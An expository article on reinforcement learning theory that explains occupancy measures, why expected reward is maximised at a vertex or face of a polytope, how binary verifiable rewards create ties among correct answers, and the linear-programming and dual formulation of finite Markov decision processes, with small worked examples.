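# Deterministic optimal policies: why maximising expected reward leads to a vertex or a face, and which tied policy the optimiser picks

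## What are policies, occupancy measures and polytopes?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its actions numerical rewards and making actions with higher rewards more likely. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward. When there are finitely many situations and actions, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given situation. It may not be the only optimal policy, because when two actions tie for best, any way of dividing probability between them is also optimal.

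Such ties often arise with language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward is 1 if a program accepts the model's answer to a prompt and 0 otherwise. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of tasks with several correct answers. One prompt describes six points, some joined by lines, and asks for a colour (1, 2 or 3) at each point so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Three points are already coloured, and the model must supply the other three colours as a string of digits. The strings 113, 131, 313 and 331 work, and the other 23 possible strings fail.

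A reward-maximising model should never give a wrong answer, but the reward doesn't determine how often it should give each of the four correct ones. A model that always answers 113 earns an average reward of 1, as does a model that picks each of the four with equal probability.

### Policies and expected reward

The standard model of acting for reward over time is the finite Markov decision process. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, define it with a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, transition probabilities P, a reward r, a discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1 and a probability distribution μ over starting states. In state s, the policy π takes action a with probability π(a|s). The process then gives reward r(s,a) and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that this probability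 depends only on the present state and action, not on how the process got there.

A stochastic policy may spread its probability over several actions. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on one action in each state it reaches, which makes it a special case. The quantity to maximise is the expected discounted reward:

R(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now. These weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ puts R on the same scale as a single reward, and a reward of 1 at every step gives R = 1. Some authors leave the factor out, which multiplies every policy's score by the same constant and so doesn't change which policies are optimal.

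### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure ν of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair:

ν(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Its entries are never negative and sum to 1. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as what remains after averaging out time with a geometric distribution. If a run of the policy ends with probability 1 − γ after each action, then ν(s,a) is the probability that the last action is a, taken in state s.

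Expected reward is a simple function of ν. Cevher (2025), in *Lecture 3*, gives the derivation, which takes three moves. First, replace the reward at time t by a sum over all pairs, r(s,a) times an indicator that equals 1 if the pair at time t is (s,a) and 0 otherwise. Second, take the expectation, which turns each indicator into the probability Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a). Third, collect all the terms that belong to one pair; bounded rewards and γ below 1 make it safe to reorder the infinite sum. What multiplies r(s,a) is now exactly ν(s,a), so

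R(π) = Σ r(s,a) ν(s,a), summed over all pairs.

Expected reward is linear in ν, so a 30–70 mixture of two occupancy measures has an expected reward equal to the same mixture of their expected rewards. It also follows, as Hidajat (2026) points out in *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces*, that two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every reward function.

Expected reward is not, in general, linear in the policy itself. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) show this with a process in which the system earns a reward r only if it goes right in the first state and then up in the second. If x is the probability of going right in the first state and y is the probability of going up in the second, the expected reward is x·y·r, ignoring discounting. A policy with x = y = 3/4 earns 9/16 of r, and a policy with x = y = 1/4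 earns 1/16 of r. Averaging the two policies state by state gives x = y = 1/2, which earns 1/4 of r. If expected reward were linear in the policy, the averaged policy would earn the average of the two rewards, 5/16 of r.

A different kind of mixing does give 5/16. If we toss a fair coin once, before the first step, to choose which of the two policies to follow throughout, we average their occupancy measures. A single policy reproduces the same average. It goes right half the time in the first state. In the coin-toss mixture, three quarters of the runs that reach the second state come from the first policy, so the single policy must go up there with probability 3/4 · 3/4 + 1/4 · 1/4 = 5/8. It therefore reaches the second state and goes up with probability 1/2 · 5/8 = 5/16.

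Linearity in ν makes it easy to say where the optima lie, but not to reach them. Training a neural network changes its parameters, and Milosevic and Scherf stress that the map from parameters to occupancy measures is highly non-convex. The straight lines and flat faces of occupancy space may therefore be badly bent in parameter space, where the algorithm works.

### Polytopes, vertices and faces

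A convex combination of points is a weighted average whose weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The convex combinations of two points fill the line segment between them, and those of three points that are not in a line fill a triangle.

A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, defined by finitely many linear inequalities. A cube is a polytope, but a ball is not. A vertex is a corner of the polytope, a point that is not a weighted average of other points in it. The midpoint of a cube's edge is not a vertex because it is the average of the edge's two ends.

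A face of a polytope is the set of its points at which some linear function is largest. Height is a linear function, so a level board lowered onto a cube from above first touches it along a face. If the cube lies flat, the board touches a whole square. If the cube balances on an edge, the board touches the opposite edge, and if it stands on a corner, the board touches a single vertex. The entire cube also counts as a face, because a constant function is largest at every point.

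The occupancy measures of all the policies in a finite Markov decision process form a polytope, a classical result that Müller and Cayci restate. Its defining constraints are non-negativity and a set of equations that balance the flow into each state against the time spent there. Expected reward is a linear function on this polytope, and the set where it is largest is called the optimal face. A tie, meaning two or more actions or answers with exactly the same optimal value, can make that face larger than a point.

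### One prompt and three answers

When there is only one prompt, that prompt is the only state, each complete answer is an action, and the episode ends after one answer, so γ can be 0. The occupancy measure is then the list of answer probabilities, so expected reward is linear in the policy in this case.

This linearity depends on treating a whole answer as one action. A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text, so we could equally well treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The probability of a whole answer is then a product of token probabilities, as in the two-step case, and expected reward is again not linear in the policy.

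The set of all probability lists over n answers is a polytope called the simplex. For two answers it is a segment, for three a triangle and for four a tetrahedron. Each vertex puts probability 1 on one answer, so the vertices are the deterministic policies. If we ignore malformed outputs, the simplex for the colouring prompt has 27 vertices, and the optimal face is a tetrahedron whose vertices correspond to the four correct strings.

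A smaller example for comparing methods has three possible answers. The first two are correct and the third is wrong. Training starts from the reference policy π₀ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Expected reward is the total probability of the first two answers, which is 0.8 at the start. It reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when the third answer has probability 0. The optimal face is therefore the edge of the triangle that contains all policies of the form (p, 1 − p, 0), with p from 0 to 1. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove more generally that every policy that gives only correct answers maximises the verifiable reward, whether it always gives the same one or spreads its probability evenly over all of them.

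Entropy helps to describe a policy's position in the triangle by measuring how evenly the policy spreads probability over the answers. Its formula is H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), with natural logarithms and with 0 log 0 counted as 0. Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when all n answers are equally likely. The starting policy has entropy 1.03, about the same as an even choice among 2.8 answers.

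The KL divergence of π from another policy π₀ is D(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)), and it is zero only when the two agree. It measures how much more surprised, on average, a forecaster would be by answers drawn from π if they predicted with π₀ instead of π. The corner "always the first answer" has a divergence of 0.69 from the starting policy π₀, and the corner "always the second" has a divergence of 1.20. The order of the arguments matters. The divergence of π₀ from "always the first answer" is infinite, because that corner gives zero probability to the other answers, which π₀ produces half the time.

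### Two kinds of collapse

A policy in training usually becomes less varied, and people often call this collapse. The word covers two different events.

In collapse onto the face, the policy loses all probability on suboptimal actions. In the example, the third probability goes to 0. Maximising expected reward requires this, since any probability left on a wrong answer lowers expected reward. In collapse within the face, the policy concentrates further on one of several tied optima, so p drifts towards 1 or 0. Maximising expected reward neither requires this further concentration nor rules it out.

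Lochab and colleagues separate the two by splitting a policy into Z, the total probability of a correct answer, and q, the way the correct answers share that total. At the start of the example, Z is 0.8 and q is (0.625, 0.375). Expected reward equals Z and does not depend on q, whereas entropy depends on both. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) decompose entropy exactly into the uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct, the spread among correct answers weighted by Z, and the spread among wrong answers weighted by 1 − Z. For the starting policy, the sum is 0.50 + 0.53 + 0 = 1.03. The last term is zero because there is only one wrong answer.

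| Policy | Expected reward (Z) | First answer's share of the correct ones | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the start | 0.8 | 0.625 | 1.03 |
| (0.625, 0.375, 0) | 1 | 0.625 | 0.66 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0, 0.2) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 |

From the first row to the second, the policy loses more than a third of its entropy by dropping the wrong answer, while the correct answers keep their proportions. The policy in the last row has lost a correct answer and kept the wrong one, with no gain in reward. So a policy can concentrate on some of the correct answers before it reaches the face, and an observer can't tell from a falling entropy curve alone whether the policy is losing wrong answers or correct ones.

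Yu and colleagues use "collapse" only for the loss of variety among correct solutions, and call a shift of probability from wrong answers to correct ones "learning". They count strategies rather than strings, so a model that words each proof in only one way has not collapsed if it still produces different proofs. For the colouring prompt the two counts are the same, since each correct string is a different colouring.

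Their definition concerns concentration rather than extinction because a language model's policy never gives a possible answer probability exactly 0. The policy is a softmax, which turns scores called logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. In the example, a softmax policy can get arbitrarily close to the optimal edge but never reach it, so its endpoint is a limit. Different optimisation methods, all started from π₀, can approach different points on that edge. A method's implicit bias is its tendency to end at one particular optimum among those that the objective ranks equal.

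## Why does a linear objective reach its maximum at a vertex or on a face?

A linear objective gives each point x of a polytope the value c·x = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, where c is a fixed list of numbers. For expected reward, x is the occupancy measure and c is the list of rewards. At least one vertex reaches the largest value, and the maximisers are exactly the weighted averages of the vertices that do. The proof mainly uses the fact that an average cannot exceed its largest term.

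### Some vertex is always optimal

The proof starts from the claim that every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its vertices. *Lecture 5* (Bettiol, 2026) states this claim and gives a test for vertices. In n dimensions, a point of the polytope is a vertex exactly when n linearly independent inequalities hold there with equality. (Independent means that no inequality's list of coefficients is a linear combination of the others' lists.) A polytope has finitely many vertices because there are only finitely many ways to choose n of its inequalities. For example, a cube is defined by six inequalities, one for each side, so there are 20 ways to choose three. Eight give the corners, and the other 12 each include two opposite sides, which never meet.

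To prove the claim, take a point x that is not a vertex. It lies strictly between two other points of the polytope, so we can move a little way from x in some direction d, and equally in the opposite direction, without leaving the polytope. Any inequality that holds with equality at x keeps doing so along this line, because if a step one way made it slack, a step the other way would violate it. Now extend the line in both directions as far as the polytope allows. At each end a new inequality holds with equality, and x is a weighted average of the two ends. If an end is not a vertex, treat it in the same way. Each round adds an independent equality, so after at most n rounds only vertices remain. Substituting the averages into one another gives

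x = λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ,

where the v's are vertices and the λ's are the weights.

Because the objective is linear, the value of x is the same average of the vertices' values:

c·x = λ₁(c·v₁) + … + λₖ(c·vₖ).

Let M be the largest value at any vertex. The average on the right cannot exceed M, so no point of the polytope has a value above M. Any vertex with value M is therefore optimal.

In the three-answer example, the weights are the probabilities, and the starting policy's expected reward of 0.8 is the weighted average of the rewards at the vertices, 1, 1 and 0. In other polytopes, several different weighted averages of the vertices may give the same point. For example, the centre of a square is the midpoint of either diagonal. The proof needs only one of these averages.

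A proof in lecture notes from the University of Cambridge starts instead with an optimal point that is not a vertex and moves it both ways along a direction d. If one direction lowered the objective, the opposite direction would raise it, and the point would not be optimal. The objective is therefore constant along the line, so we can move to the end of it and stay optimal. Repeating this leads to an optimal vertex.

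### The optimal vertices span the optimal face

The set of maximisers is by definition a face, and it consists of exactly the weighted averages of the optimal vertices. Suppose that x, a weighted average of vertices, has the maximum value M. If any vertex with positive weight had a value below M, the average would be below M too, so every vertex with positive weight is optimal. Conversely, any weighted average of optimal vertices has value M.

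A tie therefore always involves at least two vertices, because a single optimal vertex would be the only maximiser. *Statistical Modeling of Combinatorial Response Data* (2025) uses this fact to show that a maximiser unique among the vertices is unique over the whole polytope, so only the finitely many vertices need to be compared.

An interior point is one from which we can move slightly towards or away from any other point of the polytope without leaving it. In the triangle of policies, the interior points are those that give all three answers positive probability. If an interior point x is optimal, then the objective is constant. To see this, take any other point y and continue the line from y through x a little further, to z = x + ε(x − y). Then

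x = (1/(1 + ε)) z + (ε/(1 + ε)) y.

Neither y nor z can have a value above M, and the weighted average of their values is M, so both have value M. Since y could be any point, the objective equals M everywhere.

A softmax policy is always an interior point, so it can be exactly optimal only if all the answers have the same reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that in decision processes, too, a constant reward makes every way of dividing time among the states optimal.

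The same argument applies inside a face. If the policy (0.7, 0.3, 0) is optimal, so is every policy on the same edge, including the one that always gives the first answer and the one that always gives the second. With a single prompt, a policy that mixes several answers can be optimal only if each of those answers would be optimal on its own.

### Which objectives favour which face?

We can also fix a point and look for the objectives that it maximises. The normal cone of a point is the set of all lists c for which that point is a maximiser. It is a cone because multiplying c by a positive number rescales the values without changing their order.

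For a square with sides from 0 to 1, the corner (1, 1) is optimal whenever c₁ and c₂ are both at least 0, so its normal cone is a quarter of the plane. The other three corners have the other three quarters. The right-hand edge is optimal when c₂ = 0 and c₁ ≥ 0, which is only a half-line. The whole square is optimal only when c = (0, 0). In general, the normal cone at any point of a polyhedron consists of all combinations, with nonnegative weights, of the coefficient lists a from the inequalities a·x ≤ b that hold with equality at that point. Allamigeon, Id-Sahra and Strub (2026) use this method throughout *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration*. At the corner (1, 1), the inequalities are x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, and the combinations of their lists, (1, 0) and (0, 1), fill the quarter-plane.

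Together, these cones form the normal fan. Allamigeon and colleagues prove that in d-dimensional space, the normal cone of a k-dimensional face has dimension d − k. An objective strictly inside that cone is maximised on exactly that face. For the triangle of policies over three answers, with rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, the cones are as follows.

| Optimal face | Rewards that make exactly this face optimal | Dimension of the face | Dimension of the cone |
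|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first answer | r₁ greater than both r₂ and r₃ | 0 | 3 |
| The edge between the first and second answers | r₁ = r₂, both greater than r₃ | 1 | 2 |
| The whole triangle | r₁ = r₂ = r₃ | 2 | 1 |

The vertices' cones together fill the three-dimensional space of rewards, and an edge's cone is the flat boundary between two of them. The example's reward, (1, 1, 0), lies on the boundary between the cones of the first two answers. For the colouring prompt, the space of rewards has 27 dimensions and the optimal tetrahedron has three, so the tetrahedron's cone has 27 − 3 = 24 dimensions.

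Every linear objective has a maximiser at some vertex, so the vertices' cones together cover the whole space of objectives. Allamigeon and colleagues use this to check by computer that a list of vertices is complete. If the list omits a vertex, the remaining cones don't cover the objectives that only that vertex maximises.

### Why random objectives have a single maximiser

If an objective c has more than one maximiser, then two different vertices v and w are tied, so c·(v − w) = 0. For each pair of vertices, the objectives that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a plane in ordinary space, which has zero volume. There are finitely many pairs, so all the objectives with ties lie in finitely many hyperplanes, whose total volume is still zero. If we draw the objective from a distribution with a probability density, the chance that it lies in any of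 these hyperplanes is 0, so the maximiser is unique with probability 1.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that the maximum is almost always at a single point for any finite set of vectors and a reward drawn from a continuous distribution. For regions that extend to infinity, *Spontaneous Reaction Silencing in Metabolic Optimization* (2009) proves the same for almost every objective that stays bounded on the region, provided that such objectives make up a set of positive volume. In two dimensions, the only exceptions are objectives perpendicular to an edge.

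Near-ties have positive probability. If we draw the rewards of two answers independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, they fall within 0.001 of each other about 0.2% of the time. With 27 answers, the two highest rewards are that close about 2.7% of the time.

### Why a 0/1 reward makes ties common

A reward that can only be 0 or 1 does not have a continuous distribution, so the theorem does not cover it. With three answers, there are eight possible reward lists, and only the three with exactly one correct answer have a unique maximiser. A checker is meant to accept every correct answer, so any prompt with more than one correct answer produces a tie.

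The optimal face can be large. Problems in the benchmark of d'Aliberti and colleagues have up to 355 distinct solutions. Even if each solution could be written in only one way, the optimal face for a problem with 355 solutions would have 355 vertices and 354 dimensions.

Ties also occur when we treat each token as an action. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, explains that a 0/1 reward for the final outcome gives many actions the same optimal value, because many paths lead to a correct result. In the colouring prompt, with no discounting and one digit per token, a digit has optimal value 1 if a correct string is still possible after it, and 0 otherwise. The correct strings are 113, 131, 313 and 331, so 1 and 3 tie as the first digit and again as the second, whichever came first. The third digit has no tie, because only one choice completes a correct string.

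### A tiny change in reward can move the optimum to another vertex

With two answers, a policy gives the first answer probability p and the second 1 − p. If the second answer has reward 1 and the first has reward 1 + g, expected reward is 1 + gp. The best p depends only on the sign of the gap g.

| Gap g | Optimal p | Highest expected reward | Expected reward at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.001 | 1 | 1.001 | 1.0005 |
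| 0 | any value from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0.9995 |

A change of 0.002 in one reward moves the optimum from one end of the edge to the other. The highest achievable reward hardly changes, and a policy that stayed at the wrong end would lose only 0.001. The reward has crossed the wall between two cones of the normal fan. *Geometric combinatorics and computational molecular biology* (2015) describes the same sensitivity near cone boundaries in a model of RNA sequences.

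Xu proves the general version for decision processes. Changing every reward by at most δ changes the optimal value of any action by at most δ/(1 − γ), so optimal values vary continuously with the reward, but the optimal policy may not. If a rule selects one deterministic optimal policy for each reward function, then wherever finitely many actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make an unselected one the unique optimum, so the selected policy jumps. A rule that divides probability evenly among m tied actions also jumps, because after the change it puts all the probability on one action. This moves (m − 1)/m of the probability, or three quarters when four actions tie.

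Xu also shows that these jumps are restricted. If the rewards converge to a limit and their optimal actions converge too, the limiting action is optimal for the limiting reward. In the table, p = 1 stays optimal as g falls to 0 from above, and p = 0 stays optimal as g rises to 0 from below. A small enough change in the rewards can therefore remove tied actions from the optimal set, but it cannot add an action that was clearly worse.

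A designer can use this sensitivity to choose among tied answers. Xu cites a method by Aggarwal and Welleck in which a correct answer earns 1 and every answer loses 0.0003 for each token by which it misses a requested length. A correct answer that is 100 tokens off earns 0.97, so only correct answers of exactly the requested length earn 1. The trained models learned to control their length, and Xu interprets the penalty as a tie-breaker. That interpretation fits small deviations better than large ones, because a correct answer that is more than about 3,333 tokens off scores lower than a wrong answer of the right length.

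There is less evidence that tiny changes in reward cause large jumps in trained models. Xu trained two versions of a 72-billion-parameter model on the same data, slightly changing the safety reward for one, and found marked differences on safety and human-value tests. But the theorem concerns exact optima, which training may not reach. Xu also notes that training noise makes results vary from run to run, so comparing two models cannot show how much of the difference came from the reward.

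### Convex and concave objectives

A function f is convex if its value at a weighted average of points is never more than the same average of its values at those points. The vertex proof then still works, with an inequality in place of an equality:

f(x) ≤ λ₁f(v₁) + … + λₖf(vₖ) ≤ the largest value of f at a vertex.

So a convex objective on a polytope also reaches its maximum at a vertex. This is a special case of Bauer's maximum principle, which Bachir (2018) states for compact convex sets, including infinite-dimensional ones, in *Extension Of The Bauer's Maximum Principle For Compact Metrizable Sets*. The general statement replaces vertices with extreme points, which are points that do not lie strictly between two other points of the set. For example, every point on the surface of a ball is extreme. The function must also be upper semicontinuous, so its value may jump upwards at a point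 but not downwards.

The maximisers of a convex objective need not form a face. The sum of squared probabilities, π₁² + π₂² + π₃², equals 1 at all three corners of the triangle and is less than 1 everywhere else, so its maximisers are three separate points. As with linear objectives, a small change to the objective can break such ties. Bachir proves that, on a compact convex set with a notion of distance, an arbitrarily small change to a convex objective can leave it with a single maximiser, at an extreme point.

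Unlike a linear objective, a strictly concave objective has a higher value at the average of two different points than the average of its values at those points. It therefore cannot have two maximisers, since their midpoint would be better than either. The single maximiser may be a vertex, but it can also lie in the interior. For example, d'Aliberti and colleagues measure variety by the chance that two correct samples are different solutions. For two solutions with shares q and 1 − q, that chance is 2q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 0.5, the midpoint of the edge.

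Expected reward minus a KL penalty, β·D(π, π₀) with β > 0, is strictly concave in π. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that its unique maximiser is proportional to π₀(a)·exp(r(a)/β), where r(a) is the reward of answer a. If π₀ gives every answer positive probability, so does the maximiser, which is therefore an interior point. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the maximiser is approximately (0.572, 0.343, 0.084), so it still gives the wrong answer about 8% of the time. The penalty also stops the optimal policy from jumping when the reward gap changes sign. With two answers, an even reference policy and β = 0.1, changing the gap from −0.001 to +0.001 raises the optimal p only from 0.4975 to 0.5025.

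## How does finding an optimal policy become a linear program?

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure ν, and the possible occupancy measures are exactly the vectors ν that satisfy one linear equation for each state and have no negative entries.

The following process is small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, and in each the system can stay or switch to the other state. Staying gives a reward of 1 in state 1 and c in state 2, and switching gives no reward. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and a run is equally likely to start in either state. There are four deterministic policies, each written as the action in state 1 followed by the action in state 2, so (stay, switch) means staying in state 1 and switching in state 2.

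### The flow equations

Let ν(s) be the sum of ν(s,a) over all actions a. This is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s, also called the mass at s:

ν(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s)

The term for t = 0 is (1 − γ)μ(s), since μ is the distribution of the starting state. At any later time, the system can be in s only if it moved there from some state s′ after some action a′. So for t ≥ 1,

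Pr(sₜ = s) = Σ P(s|s′,a′) · Pr(sₜ₋₁ = s′, aₜ₋₁ = a′), summed over all pairs (s′,a′).

Time t has γ times the weight of time t − 1. When we add up all the later terms with their weights, the probabilities on the right therefore combine into γ·ν(s′,a′), and we get

ν(s) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) ν(s′,a′).

The mass at each state s equals (1 − γ)μ(s) plus γ times the mass arriving there, including any from s itself. Milosevic and Scherf call these the Bellman flow equations.

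Adding the equations over all states shows that the total mass m satisfies m = (1 − γ) + γm, so m = 1. We therefore don't need a separate constraint to make the entries sum to 1. Since the entries are also nonnegative, they all lie between 0 and 1, so the constraints define a bounded region, which is a polytope.

Van Roy (2025), in *Linear Programming*, interprets the flow equations using a process that never ends. After each action, the system continues with probability γ and otherwise jumps to a fresh starting state. In this process, ν is the ordinary long-run share of time spent on each pair, and the equations mean that the system enters each state as often as it leaves it.

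For the two-state process, the equations are

ν(1,stay) + ν(1,switch) = 0.25 + 0.5 · [ν(1,stay) + ν(2,switch)]

ν(2,stay) + ν(2,switch) = 0.25 + 0.5 · [ν(2,stay) + ν(1,switch)].

A deterministic policy sets one entry to 0 in each state, which leaves two equations in two unknowns. For (stay, switch), the second equation gives ν(2,switch) = 0.25. The first becomes ν(1,stay) = 0.25 + 0.5 · ν(1,stay) + 0.125, so ν(1,stay) = 0.75. The same method gives the values for the other policies.

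| Policy | ν(1,stay) | ν(1,switch) | ν(2,stay) | ν(2,switch) | Expected reward | At c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (stay, stay) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5c | 0.75 |
| (stay, switch) | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (switch, stay) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75c | 0.375 |
| (switch, switch) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

### Every solution belongs to a policy

We now know that every policy's occupancy measure satisfies the flow equations. If other lists of numbers satisfied them too, the best solution might not correspond to any policy. This can't happen, because any nonnegative ν that satisfies the equations is the occupancy measure of the policy

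π(a|s) = ν(s,a) / ν(s).

If ν(s) = 0, the formula is undefined, but any action probabilities will work because the policy never reaches s. Müller and Cayci make all actions equally likely there.

The proof follows the lecture notes *Linear Programming Methods* (2009). By the definition of π, ν(s,a) = ν(s)π(a|s) for every pair. Let P_π(s|s′) be the probability that the system moves from s′ to s in one step under π. The flow equations become

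ν(s) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ ν(s′) P_π(s|s′), summed over all states s′.

Since ν is on both sides, we can replace each ν(s′) on the right by its own equation. This gives

ν(s) = (1 − γ) · [Pr(s₀ = s) + γ Pr(s₁ = s)] + a remainder,

where the probabilities are those of a run that follows π. The remainders of all the states add up to γ². Each further substitution produces the term for one more time step and multiplies the total remainder by γ, so the remainder shrinks to 0. What is left is (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), which is exactly the share of time that π spends in s. Multiplying by π(a|s) gives ν(s,a), as required.

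The flow equations also hold for a policy that uses the whole history, or one that bases every action on a coin tossed at the start, because their derivation did not require the policy to depend only on the present state. For any such policy, the converse gives a policy without memory that has the same occupancy measure, and so the same expected reward. Memory therefore can't increase the maximum expected reward in a finite Markov decision process.

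If every state has a positive starting probability μ(s), then ν(s) ≥ (1 − γ)μ(s) > 0, so the formula determines π in every state and different policies have different occupancy measures. Without this condition, different policies may have the same occupancy measure. For example, if every run of the two-state process started in state 1, both (stay, stay) and (stay, switch) would have ν(1,stay) = 1, because neither would ever reach state 2.

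As in the coin-toss example, averaging the expected rewards of several policies means averaging their occupancy measures. The formula then gives a single policy whose occupancy measure is that average. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) uses this method to combine all the policies from a training run into one.

In the two-state process, the half-and-half average of the occupancy measures of (stay, stay) and (stay, switch) is

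ν(1,stay) = 0.625, ν(1,switch) = 0, ν(2,stay) = 0.25, ν(2,switch) = 0.125.

When a fair coin chooses between (stay, stay) and (stay, switch), the probability of staying in state 2 is therefore 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.125) = 2/3. The policy (stay, stay) spends half its discounted time in state 2 and (stay, switch) spends a quarter, so two thirds of the mixture's discounted time there comes from (stay, stay), which always stays, and the rest from (stay, switch), which never does. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) obtains the policy for such a mixture from Bayes' rule.

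A policy that always stays in state 1 and stays in state 2 with probability 1/2 has a different occupancy measure. Its entries are 2/3 for staying in state 1 and 1/6 each for staying and switching in state 2. This is a mixture of the occupancy measures of (stay, stay), with weight 1/3, and (stay, switch), with weight 2/3. The midpoint between two policies therefore depends on whether we average their occupancy measures or their action probabilities.

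### The linear program

The occupancy measures are exactly the nonnegative solutions of the flow equations, so finding an optimal policy amounts to this linear program:

maximise Σ r(s,a) ν(s,a)

subject to ν(s) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) ν(s′,a′) for every state s,

and ν(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair (s,a).

The linear program has one unknown, ν(s,a), for each state-action pair and one equation for each state. Dividing each ν(s,a) in a solution by ν(s) gives an optimal policy.

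The two-state program has four unknowns and two equations, so its polytope is two-dimensional. Solving the equations for the two "stay" entries gives

ν(1,stay) = 0.5 − 2ν(1,switch) + ν(2,switch)

ν(2,stay) = 0.5 − 2ν(2,switch) + ν(1,switch).

We can therefore draw the polytope in a plane with ν(1,switch) on one axis and ν(2,switch) on the other. It is a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (0, 0.25), (0.25, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). These are the four deterministic policies, in the order of the table. Expected reward is

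0.5 + 0.5c − (2 − c) · ν(1,switch) + (1 − 2c) · ν(2,switch).

When c is below 0.5, switching in state 2 raises the reward and switching in state 1 lowers it, so (stay, switch) is the best corner. When c is between 0.5 and 2, switching in either state lowers the reward, so (stay, stay) is best. When c is above 2, the reward in state 2 is high enough to make leaving state 1 worthwhile, so (switch, stay) is best.

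At c = 0.5, the last term vanishes, and expected reward is 0.75 − 1.5 · ν(1,switch). It is largest where ν(1,switch) = 0, which is the whole edge between (stay, stay) and (stay, switch). An optimal policy must therefore choose "stay" in state 1 but may choose either action in state 2. The policy with probability 2/3 and the one with probability 1/2 are both on this edge, and both earn 0.75.

### The dual program and the optimal value function

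Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, that looks for the best bound on its objective. To find a bound here, choose a number V(s) for each state, multiply the flow equation for s by V(s), and add the results over all states. Collecting the terms that contain each ν(s,a) and subtracting the expected reward from both sides gives

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s)V(s) − Σ r(s,a)ν(s,a) = Σ ν(s,a) g(s,a),

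where g(s,a) = V(s) − r(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′).

*Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) proves the corresponding identity for processes that end after a fixed number of steps, and calls g the Bellman slack. If all the slacks are nonnegative, so is the right-hand side, because ν is nonnegative too. In that case, no policy can earn more than (1 − γ) Σ μ(s)V(s). The dual program finds the lowest bound of this type:

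minimise (1 − γ) Σ μ(s)V(s)

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) for every pair (s,a).

Its solution is the optimal value function V*. For each state s, V*(s) is the largest expected discounted reward that any policy can earn when it starts in s. (Here V* leaves out the factor 1 − γ.) It satisfies Bellman's equation:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V*(s′) ]

V* therefore meets all the constraints of the dual program, since it is at least as large as the expression in brackets for every action. Cevher and Van Roy both prove that any other V that meets them is at least as large as V* in every state. Let TV be the function that we get by putting V in place of V* on the right-hand side of Bellman's equation. The constraints are then simply V ≥ TV. Raising V can't lower TV, so applying T to both sides gives TV ≥ T²V, and repeating this gives

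V ≥ TV ≥ T²V ≥ T³V ≥ …

Each application of T multiplies the largest distance from V* by at most γ, so the sequence converges to V*, and therefore V ≥ V*. Because V* is the lowest choice in every state, it solves the dual program whatever the weights μ(s). If the weights are all positive, it is the only solution.

Any policy that uses only actions attaining the maximum in Bellman's equation reaches the bound. The slack is zero on every state-action pair it uses, so its expected reward is exactly (1 − γ) Σ μ(s)V*(s). The two programs therefore have the same optimal value, a property called strong duality.

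Each program is the dual of the other, and authors differ on which one they call the primal. Cevher uses the term for the program over value functions, while Van Roy uses it for the program over occupancy measures.

In the two-state process, the dual constraints are V(1) ≥ 1 + 0.5V(1), V(1) ≥ 0.5V(2), V(2) ≥ c + 0.5V(2) and V(2) ≥ 0.5V(1). The first simplifies to V(1) ≥ 2 and the third to V(2) ≥ 2c. At c = 0.5, the lowest values that satisfy all four are V*(1) = 2 and V*(2) = 1. The bound is 0.5 · (0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · 1) = 0.75, which both tied policies attain.

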